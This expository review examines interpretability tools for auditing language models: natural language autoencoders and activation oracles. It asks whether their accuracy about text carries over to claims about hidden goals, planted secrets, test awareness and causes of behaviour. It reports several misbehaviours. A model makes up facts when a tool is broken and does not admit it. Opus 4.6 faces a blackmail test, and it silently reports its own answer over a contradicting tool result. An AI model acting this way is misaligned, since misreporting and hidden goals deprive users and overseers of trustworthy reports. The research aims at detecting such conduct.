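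Suppose an auditor tests the "leaf" oracle on models that hide "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". The oracle names the hidden word about 71% of the time, and the auditor expects the same for "leaf", where the true figure is about half that. The first four results fail to predict the one the auditor needs, even though all five tests use the same question about the same kind of fact. A claim about a text and a claim about a motive have far less in common than these tests do.

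The experiment used five words and one small model, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. Not every tool fails this way, since the NLA that revealed the hidden goal also started as a copy of a model with a secret.

### Changing how likely the model is to suspect a test

Nobody knows whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that the blackmail scenario was a test, but researchers can make suspicion more or less likely and see whether the explanations change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in three ways. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of 50 sampled explanations referred to a test. Their automated grader's labels matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

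| What the researchers changed | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared test transcripts with real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% for real coding sessions |
| Added or subtracted a direction for "being tested" | Awareness rises or falls | Moved as predicted on all six tests |
| Rewrote the prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

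On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

The 4% figure comes from two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The figure is still useful for judging false mentions, because with 50 explanations per transcript, it corresponds to less than one false mention per thousand explanations. The rate was also low for real conversations containing harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which look more like safety tests.

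The NLA's explanations therefore do not always mention suspicion, but when they do, the underlying state may be something else. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state encoding how artificial a prompt is, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would respond in the same way to all of these changes. A model could recognise a benchmark's format without believing that it is being tested. Some of the explanations that counted as aware support this reading. One gives the genre as "2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", and another mentions the format of a well-known coding benchmark.

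Adding a direction for "being tested" does not fully answer this objection. The researchers derived the direction by comparing a prompt that tells the model it is being tested with one that doesn't. If an NLA then mentions a test, it may be reading the concept they added, as in the experiment with 58 concepts.

A cleaner test would change the model's belief while keeping the prompt the same. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents stating that an unusual prompt format appears only in tests, and another on documents stating that only real customers use it. They would then give both copies the same prompt in that format. If an NLA for the original model mentioned a test when applied to the first copy but not the second, the prompt's appearance could not explain the difference.

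Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something. They don't claim that it is calibrated. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the rule of counting any one of 50 explanations is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written statements did.

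### Steering with an edited explanation

The "rabbit" to "mouse" edit changed the couplet's rhyme about half the time when researchers added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation. When they instead replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. Replacing the activation worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

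Since an edit containing "mouse" might simply promote that word, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second experiment whose edit does not name the desired output. A line of code in the prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the line was missing, it always gave an odd number. NLA explanations stated that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference at a single token, the bracket that closes the line of code. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did.

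They take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The result would then show that the state affects the model's choice, but the state might be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer rather than a belief.

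Another weakness of the design is that deleting the reward might work just as well as turning it into a penalty. The user had asked for an odd number, so any edit that weakened the reward's influence would produce more odd numbers. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Steering can succeed even if the original explanation was false. The steering direction comes from running two pieces of text through the reconstructor, and a person could write both without looking at the activation. A successful edit therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the model, but not that the verbalizer described the activation correctly.

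An experiment with Gemma-3-27B suggests that a direction taken from another problem is a better baseline than a random direction. Researchers picked 65 mathematics problems that the model had got wrong and for which the NLA's explanation seemed to contain a mistake or an irrelevant idea. They edited out that part and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited explanations, which corrected 11 of the 65 answers. Steering with the direction from a different problem corrected 10, so a problem's own edit worked only about as well as one made for another problem.

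### Traits, hints and inventions

In Bazzani and Mossing's test of latent knowledge, Qwen3-8B reported an author's age, period or native language better from explanations than from the text. Bazzani and Mossing used 901 blog posts, 996 prose excerpts and 849 essays, and removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. The known fact is about the author, not the model. A correct explanation shows that the tool could recover the trait from the activation, but not that Qwen inferred it while reading, because the verbalizer may have inferred it from clues in the activation.

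Bazzani and Mossing's test with misleading marks comes closer to the model's reasoning because it concerns what caused a mistake. Qwen answered each question five times with the mark and five times without it, and they kept only questions on which at least four of the five answers agreed. This left 438 questions on which the mark had caused the mistake and 438 on which Qwen made the same mistake without it, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the NLA's explanation at the misleading mark, together with 48 labelled explanations from other questions, and estimated the probability that the mark had caused the mistake.

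Improvements to the NLA that raised most other scores had little effect on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case no tool that reads activations could score well.

Denamganaï found otherwise on a similar task with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A probe could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. A judge who knows the right answer can often guess that a hint caused a wrong answer without any evidence about the model, because a hint that points to a random option usually points to a wrong one. Once Denamganaï had removed this shortcut, judges who read the explanations recovered little about the hint's role. A probe can also pick up on something that merely accompanies the hint's influence, so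 its success does not prove that the activation records the influence itself. But the activation did contain at least some information useful for detecting that influence, and the verbalizer left it out.

In the third test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a record or finding a citation, that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing fact and did not admit it. Explanations of the made-up passages included phrases such as "mock license records". Claude judged whether each explanation indicated that the information was made up. It wrongly said so only about 1% of the time for transcripts in which Qwen had made nothing up.

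That false-alarm rate is low, but the two kinds of transcript may differ in other ways. If a transcript shows that the tool failed, a careful reader could spot the invention without an NLA. A harder comparison would use transcripts in which the tool fails and the model says so. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of their NLA.

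### Mathematics without written steps

The researchers who steered Gemma on mathematics problems had first asked whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. They had three open models answer about 900 competition problems immediately, without showing any work. They then looked at the NLA's explanation at the last token before the answer.

A few explanations looked like real working. When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation mentioned the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most were much less coherent and mentioned several methods and numbers, many of them irrelevant. The models also got most of the problems wrong. Gemma got 15% right and Llama-3.3-70B got 18%, and even on the 123 easiest problems each got only 45 right. Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers came with an explanation that described the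 mistake fairly clearly.

One of those two problems asks for the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the NLA, Gemma was looking for a pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a test for primes, and 561 is a famous example. This explanation seems to fit the error, but Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. When the researchers asked Gemma to make up explanations from the same information, 3 out of 10 mentioned Carmichael numbers, the type of pseudoprime that includes 561.

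An NLA that recovers roughly what the problem was and what the model will answer could therefore invent the steps in between. An oracle for Qwen3-8B showed clearer signs of this. When it received activations from the text of a problem, it wrote a solution even if Qwen had got the problem completely wrong. At other times it wrote a fluent solution to a different problem, and the automated graders wrongly accepted some of these.

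Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 mathematics problems. Their judge sees the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the explanation mentions a technique that Qwen could plausibly have used. Nobody knows which technique Qwen used, so an NLA could pass with a good guess.

### Predicting what a different prompt would do

*Would this change your answer?* tests claims about causes on a larger and more varied set of behaviours. It introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, and runs experiments to find out what causes it.

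In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake, which Gemma made in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, renamed them `a` and `b`.

Each experiment gives a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they dropped the claims in between. The false claims are at least somewhat plausible, since the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

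Another AI model then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also use an explanation tool or an SAE up to five times. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores cover 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
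|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. Allowing more tool calls or reading more tokens didn't help, and neither did a night of automated prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5.

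The NLA's explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The explanations that the predictor requested stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%.

Weaker clues were more common. They appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so finding one multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to 61%. But most of these clues repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

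When the NLA's explanations changed Opus 4.8's prediction, they usually moved it towards the edit having no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims. One likely reason is that Opus 4.8 took a cause's absence from the explanations as evidence against it, which is a mistake because the tool's explanations almost never include causes.

Some explanations were more actively misleading. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about listing famous streamers, which fitted the text well because xQc is one, but this was not the reason for the lookup. The predictor therefore wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant, although it had leaned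 towards the right answer without the NLA.

The NLA did help in other cases. In one, Gemma explained an odd piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimization", when it was an artifact left by a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into source code. The NLA's explanations repeated the phrase about optimization and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor rightly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and would give the same wrong answer without the surrounding code.

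### Why planted facts are easier to find

A secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. According to *Would this change your answer?*, a successful strategy is to look at which concepts are active when the model begins its turn and pick out any that don't appear in the text, so the tool only has to name the concept. In the CHIVE experiments, the cause is already in the prompt, so naming it adds nothing. For example, the parameter names `max` and `min` appear in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know whether they caused the error.

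The transcript-only reader also performs very differently in the two kinds of experiment. A transcript contains almost no information about a well-kept secret, so any success by the tool is an improvement. In the CHIVE experiments, the transcript-only reader already scored about 0.81. It is unclear how much a tool could improve on that, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

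Planted facts are a reasonable stand-in for things the model adds that aren't in the prompt, such as a goal learned in training or the belief that an English-speaking user is Russian, but a poor one for most everyday reasoning, where the model responds to what is in the prompt. A model's suspicion that it is being tested falls in between, because the prompt may never mention a test but still give plenty of reasons to guess there is one. Narrow training can also make a planted fact unusually conspicuous, and how easily a tool finds it can vary a lot with the training method.

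Good results on natural behaviour may also depend less on the tool than they seem to. The CHIVE researchers looked at four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain odd behaviour, including the replies in Russian and the rabbit rhyme. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models that predated the NLA paper. For every case and model, the NLA's explanation was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The explanations could therefore have been guessed from the behaviour alone, though they may still be correct.

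The CHIVE experiments have their own limits as a guide to audits, because they cover only behaviours whose cause researchers can isolate by editing the prompt, and most of those are simple, like a coding mistake. In their summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers point out that auditors tend to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly. Auditors also often claim only that a model knew or believed something, not that this knowledge caused its behaviour. A tool could be right about what a model knew and still be wrong about what caused its behaviour. But claims about knowledge usually matter because of what they imply about causes. For example, learning that a model thought a forbidden shortcut was legitimate is reassuring only if it would otherwise have avoided the shortcut. The researchers conclude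 that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".

### Comparing the two accuracies, one explanation at a time

None of these studies reports whether the explanations most accurate about the text also get the internal fact right. Bazzani and Mossing measure both kinds of accuracy, but on different documents, and give a separate score for each.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, come closer by comparing whole tools. For each of four publicly released NLAs, they measured how many of its statements the source text did not support. They also had a language model read only the explanations and predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. They scored these predictions by weighting the three outcomes equally, with 100 as a perfect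 score.

| Target model | Statements that the text did not support | Score for predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 65 |

The NLA with the most unsupported statements predicted behaviour almost as well as the best one, and much better than the Llama NLA, which had far fewer unsupported statements. An explanation can therefore be useful even when most of its statements lack support. But four tools for four different models are too few to establish a correlation, and Llama's behaviour may be harder to predict. The measure of support also differs from claim accuracy, because a true statement about the model's private state would normally count as unsupported. Predicting a refusal also doesn't require describing a motive, since a reader who knows what the user asked for can often predict it.

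The missing experiment would take fairly little work to run on the secret-word models. With 20 models and 100 prompts each, there are 2,000 explanations, and researchers know whether each one reveals the secret. They would also need a judge that doesn't know the secret to grade each explanation's claims about the prompt. Then they could check whether explanations with more accurate claims about the prompt reveal the secret more often.

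Comparing explanations of different prompts could mislead, as it did when psychologists combined witnesses to two different films. Researchers should therefore take perhaps ten explanations of each activation and compare them with one another. If the half that describes the text more accurately reveals the secret 60% of the time and the other half 40%, an auditor would have a reason to prefer explanations that are accurate about the text. If both halves reveal it 50% of the time, checking the text would not help to choose between explanations of the same activation. The relationship could even be negative, because an explanation has limited space and describing the secret leaves less room for the text.

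A positive result for secret words might not extend to causes, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment on the questions with misleading marks. An NLA is a poor choice for this if its explanations rarely mention the mark, because there would be too few right answers to compare. An activation oracle has to answer whatever researchers ask, so they could ask it several questions about the text and then whether the mark caused the mistake, all about the same activation. Testing many oracles this way would also show whether those most accurate about the text are also most accurate about causes, which an auditor choosing a tool needs to know.

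## Training experiments: does raising one accuracy raise the other?

Comparing many tools can show that the two accuracies are correlated, but differences in the tools' size, target model or training data could produce that correlation. Training one tool to be more accurate about the text is a more direct test. If both kinds of claim depend on the same ability, the training should also improve the tool's answers about planted facts and the causes of behaviour. If those answers don't improve, the training has probably changed something that only claims about the text depend on.

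### What changes during ordinary training

An NLA's normal training rewards reconstruction but not truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed NLAs for three Claude models through this training, using five tests in which they could anticipate what information an activation should contain. Scores rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only a little. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. But the share of false claims about the text did not fall, and the NLAs' writing steadily got worse.

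So explanations can become more informative without becoming more truthful about the text. But the input text alone would also have been enough to answer most of these tests, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on the model's reasoning. The model with the hidden goal is a better case, because an ordinary prompt contains no hint of the goal. As its NLA trained, explanations generally mentioned reward-model biases more often, with a spike halfway through that the researchers can't explain. But they measured this by counting matching words, and the count would also rise if the verbalizer brought up the subject more often without reading the activation any better.

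Bazzani and Mossing tracked more tests over 500 training iterations, averaging the results of 12 runs. Every score improved a lot in the first 100 iterations. After that they diverged, even though reconstruction kept improving.

| What the explanation had to reveal | After iteration 100 | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a misleading mark caused a mistake; the age of a blog's author | Flat | The activation may contain little of this information |
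| A plausible technique for a mathematics problem; the historical period of a book | Fell | The information may do little for reconstruction |
| A secret word; a concept added to the activations | Kept rising for most of training | The NLA was still learning to report it |

The early rise in both accuracies is weak evidence that they share a cause. Just after its warm start, a verbalizer is bad at reading any activation, so its first improvements raise almost every score. Someone who compared only early checkpoints would see all the scores rise together and wrongly expect a later gain on secret words to bring a gain on mathematics.

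### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing then rewarded accuracy directly. They took three NLAs that had completed 500 iterations and trained each for 50 more, repeating these steps:

1. The verbalizer writes eight explanations of the same activation.
2. The researchers sample four continuations of the text, each up to 40 tokens long.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text, the continuations and the shuffled explanations. It checks claims about the text against the text and forecasts against the continuations, then gives each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9.
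4. The score is added to the reward for reconstruction:

$$R = R_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.0213\cdot\frac{s-5}{4}.$$

5. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write explanations like those that earned more than the others in their group.

A score of 9 from the judge adds 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 1 subtracts the same amount, and a score of 5 changes nothing. The researchers chose the multiplier so that the judge's scores would cause about half the variation in reward, and they phased it in over the first 25 iterations.

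The judge is instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, but the scoring can still discourage them. An explanation can have at most 150 tokens, so a sentence about a motive takes up room that a true claim about the text could have used. The instructions also describe the lowest-scoring explanations as "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable", so a judge who followed that description would penalize an explanation that was mostly about the model's reasoning.

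The training substantially raised the accuracy of claims about the text, without a matching gain in accuracy about causes. Sensitivity to added concepts fell, and Bazzani and Mossing saw no meaningful loss on their other tests. Neither this training nor any of their other changes to the NLA affected results on the test with misleading marks, which comes closest to testing a claim about reasoning.

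This doesn't rule out a shared ability, because the activations may contain too little information about the marks' influence. However, Denamganaï's probe did find some such information on a similar task. The secret-word task is a fairer test because ordinary training was still improving its score. The researchers report no meaningful loss on it, but they don't single out a gain.

They also compared each NLA with its own earlier version, not with a copy that had trained for 50 more iterations on reconstruction alone, so some of the changes could come from the extra training. That is unlikely to explain the lower sensitivity to added concepts, because ordinary training mostly raised that sensitivity. A more plausible explanation is that the verbalizer learned to leave out whatever doesn't fit the text, including added concepts, which are in the activation but not in the text. But secret words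 are also missing from the text, and the score for those held up, so this can't be the full explanation.

### Becoming accurate by becoming vague

Bazzani and Mossing kept the factuality training short because penalizing false claims throughout training reduced them mainly by making the NLAs' explanations vaguer and more hedged.

One text announces a university's Korean-language event whose winner will receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Loyola Chicago and attributed it to a UC Berkeley student organization. Both claims are wrong. The NLA trained against false claims described an academic event about Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting". This is true but leaves out almost everything that distinguishes the text from other university announcements.

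A model can score higher under such a reward by being vague. Suppose a correct specific claim earns one point, a false one loses one point, and a vague one earns nothing. A specific claim then raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be true. If a false claim loses two points, the threshold rises to 67%. The Opus 4.6 NLA got only about 24% of its details right, so it would score higher under either rule by leaving most of them out.

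Leaving out claims about details also raises claim accuracy, even if the tool gets no better at reading activations. For example, if a tool makes 5 claims about themes, of which 64% are true on average, and 15 about details, of which 24% are true, its overall accuracy is 34%. If it drops 12 of the claims about details and changes nothing else, its accuracy rises to 49%. A fair comparison of two versions of a tool would therefore compare their accuracy on themes and details separately.

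A reader may still prefer the vaguer tool, since "a university" is less misleading than the wrong university. But its higher score doesn't justify more trust in its claims about motives. Even the 50-iteration version made explanations slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on a scale scored by Claude Opus 4.8, so vagueness may account for part of its gain too.

### Rewarding names, gist and details

Another way to prevent vagueness is to reward correct specifics. One experiment with an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B added a fact check to the reconstruction reward. A program extracted the names, numbers and similar items from each explanation and calculated the share that appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the reconstruction score barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419.

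This NLA's specific details mattered for reconstruction even when they were false. Replacing all of an explanation's names, numbers and quotations with others of the same type lowered the reconstruction score by 0.22, while rewriting its topics and style lowered it by 0.07. Dingeto found that changing a single claim rarely mattered, but that may be because several other claims carried similar information.

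The new reward seems to have replaced wrong names with correct ones that worked as well for reconstruction. The explanations conveyed about as much of the activation as before. The experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning, and the easiest way to satisfy the fact check is text inversion, which means recovering names from the text.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* examines in more detail how accuracy spreads from one kind of claim to another. Its method, AVPO, trains a model to reconstruct a short text from a single activation. The model writes eight versions, and a judge scores how well each one lets a reader answer one question about the text's gist and another about a detail. A third score measures how many names and numbers match those in the original text. Preference training on pairs of versions then makes the model more likely to write the better version and less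 likely to write the worse one.

The researchers also trained separate models on each score alone:

| What the training rewarded | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Names and numbers only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |

Rewarding gist improved answers about details even more than rewarding details did, so training can improve accuracy on claims it doesn't reward. But rewarding gist also made names and numbers less accurate, and rewarding names and numbers hardly affected the other two scores. All three columns concern facts about the same short texts, and these facts have much more in common with one another than with claims about a motive.

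On new material, the full method improved accuracy on some facts but reduced it on others. After four rounds of preference training, the model for Llama-3.1-8B improved its score for recovering the intent of harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.77. On summaries of medical notes, it got better at the patient's main complaint but worse at facts the rewards rarely covered. Its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as guessing with no information, and its accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%.

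With this method, the model also made up patients' names in only 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for tools trained to answer questions. The rate was already 6% before preference training, so the low rate can't be attributed to the rewards. The model mostly left names out, and got them right just 3% of the time.

### Why a score is worth less after training on it

A tool can score well on claims about the text because it reads activations well, or because it has a skill that helps only with text, such as avoiding risky details. Suppose that a tool's score is the sum of a reading component $r$ and a text-only component $t$, and that the two vary independently across ordinary tools. Under standard assumptions, if one tool scores $d$ points higher than another, its reading component is on average higher by

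$$d\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ measure how much each component varies. If they vary equally, a 20-point lead implies a 10-point advantage in reading.

This rule describes why untrained tools differ, so it may fail when a developer trains a tool on its score. Training raises the reward by whatever route is easiest. Suppose it raises the score by 20 points. An auditor applying the rule would expect reading to improve by 10 points, but if the easiest route was vagueness, the whole gain is in $t$ and the tool reads no better than before.

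Training can also remove the differences that made a score informative. In the earlier example of readers and guessers, a good score on text claims was evidence of a reader only if guessers did worse on those claims. If training raises both types to 90% accuracy on text claims, we can no longer use those scores to distinguish them.

The clearest demonstration comes from Dingeto, who tried to train a verbalizer to make claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods raised the score they rewarded, but an independent audit of individual claims found no improvement at any threshold. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the score counted.

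The AVPO results are more mixed. The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the gist and detail rewards and graded the main test, so some of the gain could come from fitting that model's grading biases. Further rounds of training also made the output more repetitive. In the version that used Qwen3-4B to read Llama's activations, the share of outputs dominated by repeated phrases rose from under 2% to 37% as the main score rose from 0.39 to 0.62. But a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the harmful requests, and those scores still improved clearly. A score used in training can therefore remain useful for closely related claims, which is a reason to test each kind of claim separately instead of dismissing every gain.

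### Changing the target model instead of the tool

If an activation doesn't contain a fact, no reward can teach a tool to read it there. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen information readable. Small linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover facts with known answers, such as which words appeared recently. The model learns to minimize

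$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}},$$

where the first term is its ordinary error in predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets how much the second matters. After training, Dingeto discards these predictors and tests the model with new probes, in case the model and its original predictors have developed a private code.

In the artificial story and marketplace settings, new NLAs for these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. When its NLA mentioned words of the chosen kind, about 44% of them were in the text, compared with 6% for an NLA trained on an ordinary version of the model. Probes recovered the words much more reliably than the NLA did, so making information readable was not enough to get the verbalizer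 to report it.

The improvement did not extend to information that training had not covered. Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones and tested whether a probe could tell the true claims from the false. For words that training had covered, the probe scored the true claim higher in about 95% of pairs. For words that training had not covered, it did so in 66% of pairs, no better than the ordinary model's 70%.

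RECAP also had a problem with using a score as a training target. When the predictors had to report which of 512 mostly rare words were present, they reached a low error by always answering "absent", and new probes could recover no extra information. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this.

The main obstacle for auditors is that the predictors need correct answers, which nobody has for a model's private motives. Even with such answers, success would show only that the model stores the information. Dingeto found that altering the activations where the probes read them barely changed the model's behaviour. Within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors, the chosen information again becomes harder to read, so a developer would have to maintain its readability.

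### Getting oracles to express doubt

An oracle that indicated when its answers were unreliable would be easier to trust, even if it got no more of them right. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* therefore recommends training oracles explicitly for calibration, so that they express uncertainty instead of giving vague or invented answers.

In a related experiment, Bauer and colleagues used preference training to reduce invention and vagueness in the oracle's answers, but the results were unstable and the oracle often ended up giving nearly the same answer to everything. They then tried reinforcement learning with a language-model judge, which rewarded answers for being specific, useful and not obviously wrong, and for changing when the oracle received activations from a different context. Some test scores rose and others fell. In a forum post about the work, they call this use of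 a judge "a bit doomed", because the judge could not reliably recognise a good answer and because there are few statements about activations that anyone can verify.

Measuring an oracle's uncertainty from outside has worked better. In the secret-word task, the original oracle was right 47% of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked it ten times per case and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. They kept answers in 19% of cases, and 94% of those were right.

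*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles without training the oracles to report it. An oracle's own rating from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. For example, one oracle gave 100% both to the correct word, "blue", and to a wrong answer. Over twenty attempts, the correct answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. When the oracle had to answer in its own words, how often an answer recurred across attempts was the best-calibrated measure. If the auditor could list the 20 possible words in advance, scoring each word directly worked better.

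Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune the agreement method. This improves on calibrating with claims about the text, because a secret word is a fact about the model. But the tuning relies on later questions being of the same kind. An auditor asking about a motive usually can't list the possible answers or find five labelled examples, and an oracle that makes the same guess every time would look certain.

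### Could accuracy about the text still spread?

The best evidence that accuracy spreads from checkable questions to other questions comes from activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues trained these oracles almost entirely on checkable answers, yet the oracles can reveal planted secrets and goals. Karvonen and colleagues also report that oracles improve with more training data and more varied data. Learning to answer checkable questions must therefore teach an oracle something about reading activations that it can use on other questions.

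Bauer and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained the oracle on new questions about what a model would write next. Its scores rose on a wide range of tests, although it at first invented more details because it was making more specific claims. When a kind of training helped, most of the gain came in the first tenth of the run, much as every NLA score rose early in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments.

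The results for later stages of NLA training are less encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers from four stages of NLA training into oracles. All of them did better than an oracle with no earlier practice at reading activations, but those from later stages were not consistently better, and the one from the warm start sometimes beat them. The researchers also gave some oracles simpler practice, reproducing the text just before an activation, which often worked about as well. On one test, however, after two or three million examples, these oracles output attempts at the preceding text instead of answering the question.

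Raising accuracy about the text therefore seems to help a tool that can barely read activations, but there is little sign that raising it further improves claims about reasoning. More varied training has a better record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest extending it to questions about experiments on the model's internals, such as what would happen if researchers replaced part of an activation. Those answers are checkable and concern what the model uses, so they are much closer to the claims auditors care about. Developers would still need to keep some types of experiment out of training to test whether the tool had learned to recognise causes in general or just the ones it had practised on.

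## Reports from audits of released models

Auditors of a real model have no planted fact to test a tool against. They usually start with odd behaviour, read explanations for a possible cause, and look for other evidence. Anthropic describes much of this work in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the methods it tried. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what NLAs added to the same audit.

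### Replies in the wrong language

The replies in Russian that led to faulty training data were part of a wider problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts in which early versions of Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer was therefore not bringing up foreign languages at random.

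The word "vodka" was an obvious cue in the Russian transcript, but the explanations mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They began to suspect the training data, where they later found the translated prompts with untranslated answers.

This is the best-supported of the published cases, because the confirming evidence came from neither the activations nor the transcript, and the search could easily have found nothing. However, the evidence confirms where the behaviour came from, not what the model believed. A model trained on those examples might learn to guess a user's native language, or it might learn only to answer certain English prompts in Russian. "Russian" could show up early in its activations either way, so counting mentions of a language doesn't distinguish a belief about the user from preparation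 for the reply.

### A tool result that the model ignored

The auditors of Opus 4.6 also noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions said that the user couldn't see tool results and that it must report them accurately.

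The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and then relied on its own answer. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the result.

The researchers checked the first part of this story with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When the model answered, it drew on both the tool's result and its own earlier result, but more on its own. The NLA couldn't provide this last finding, since an explanation of one activation doesn't show which earlier tokens the model is drawing on.

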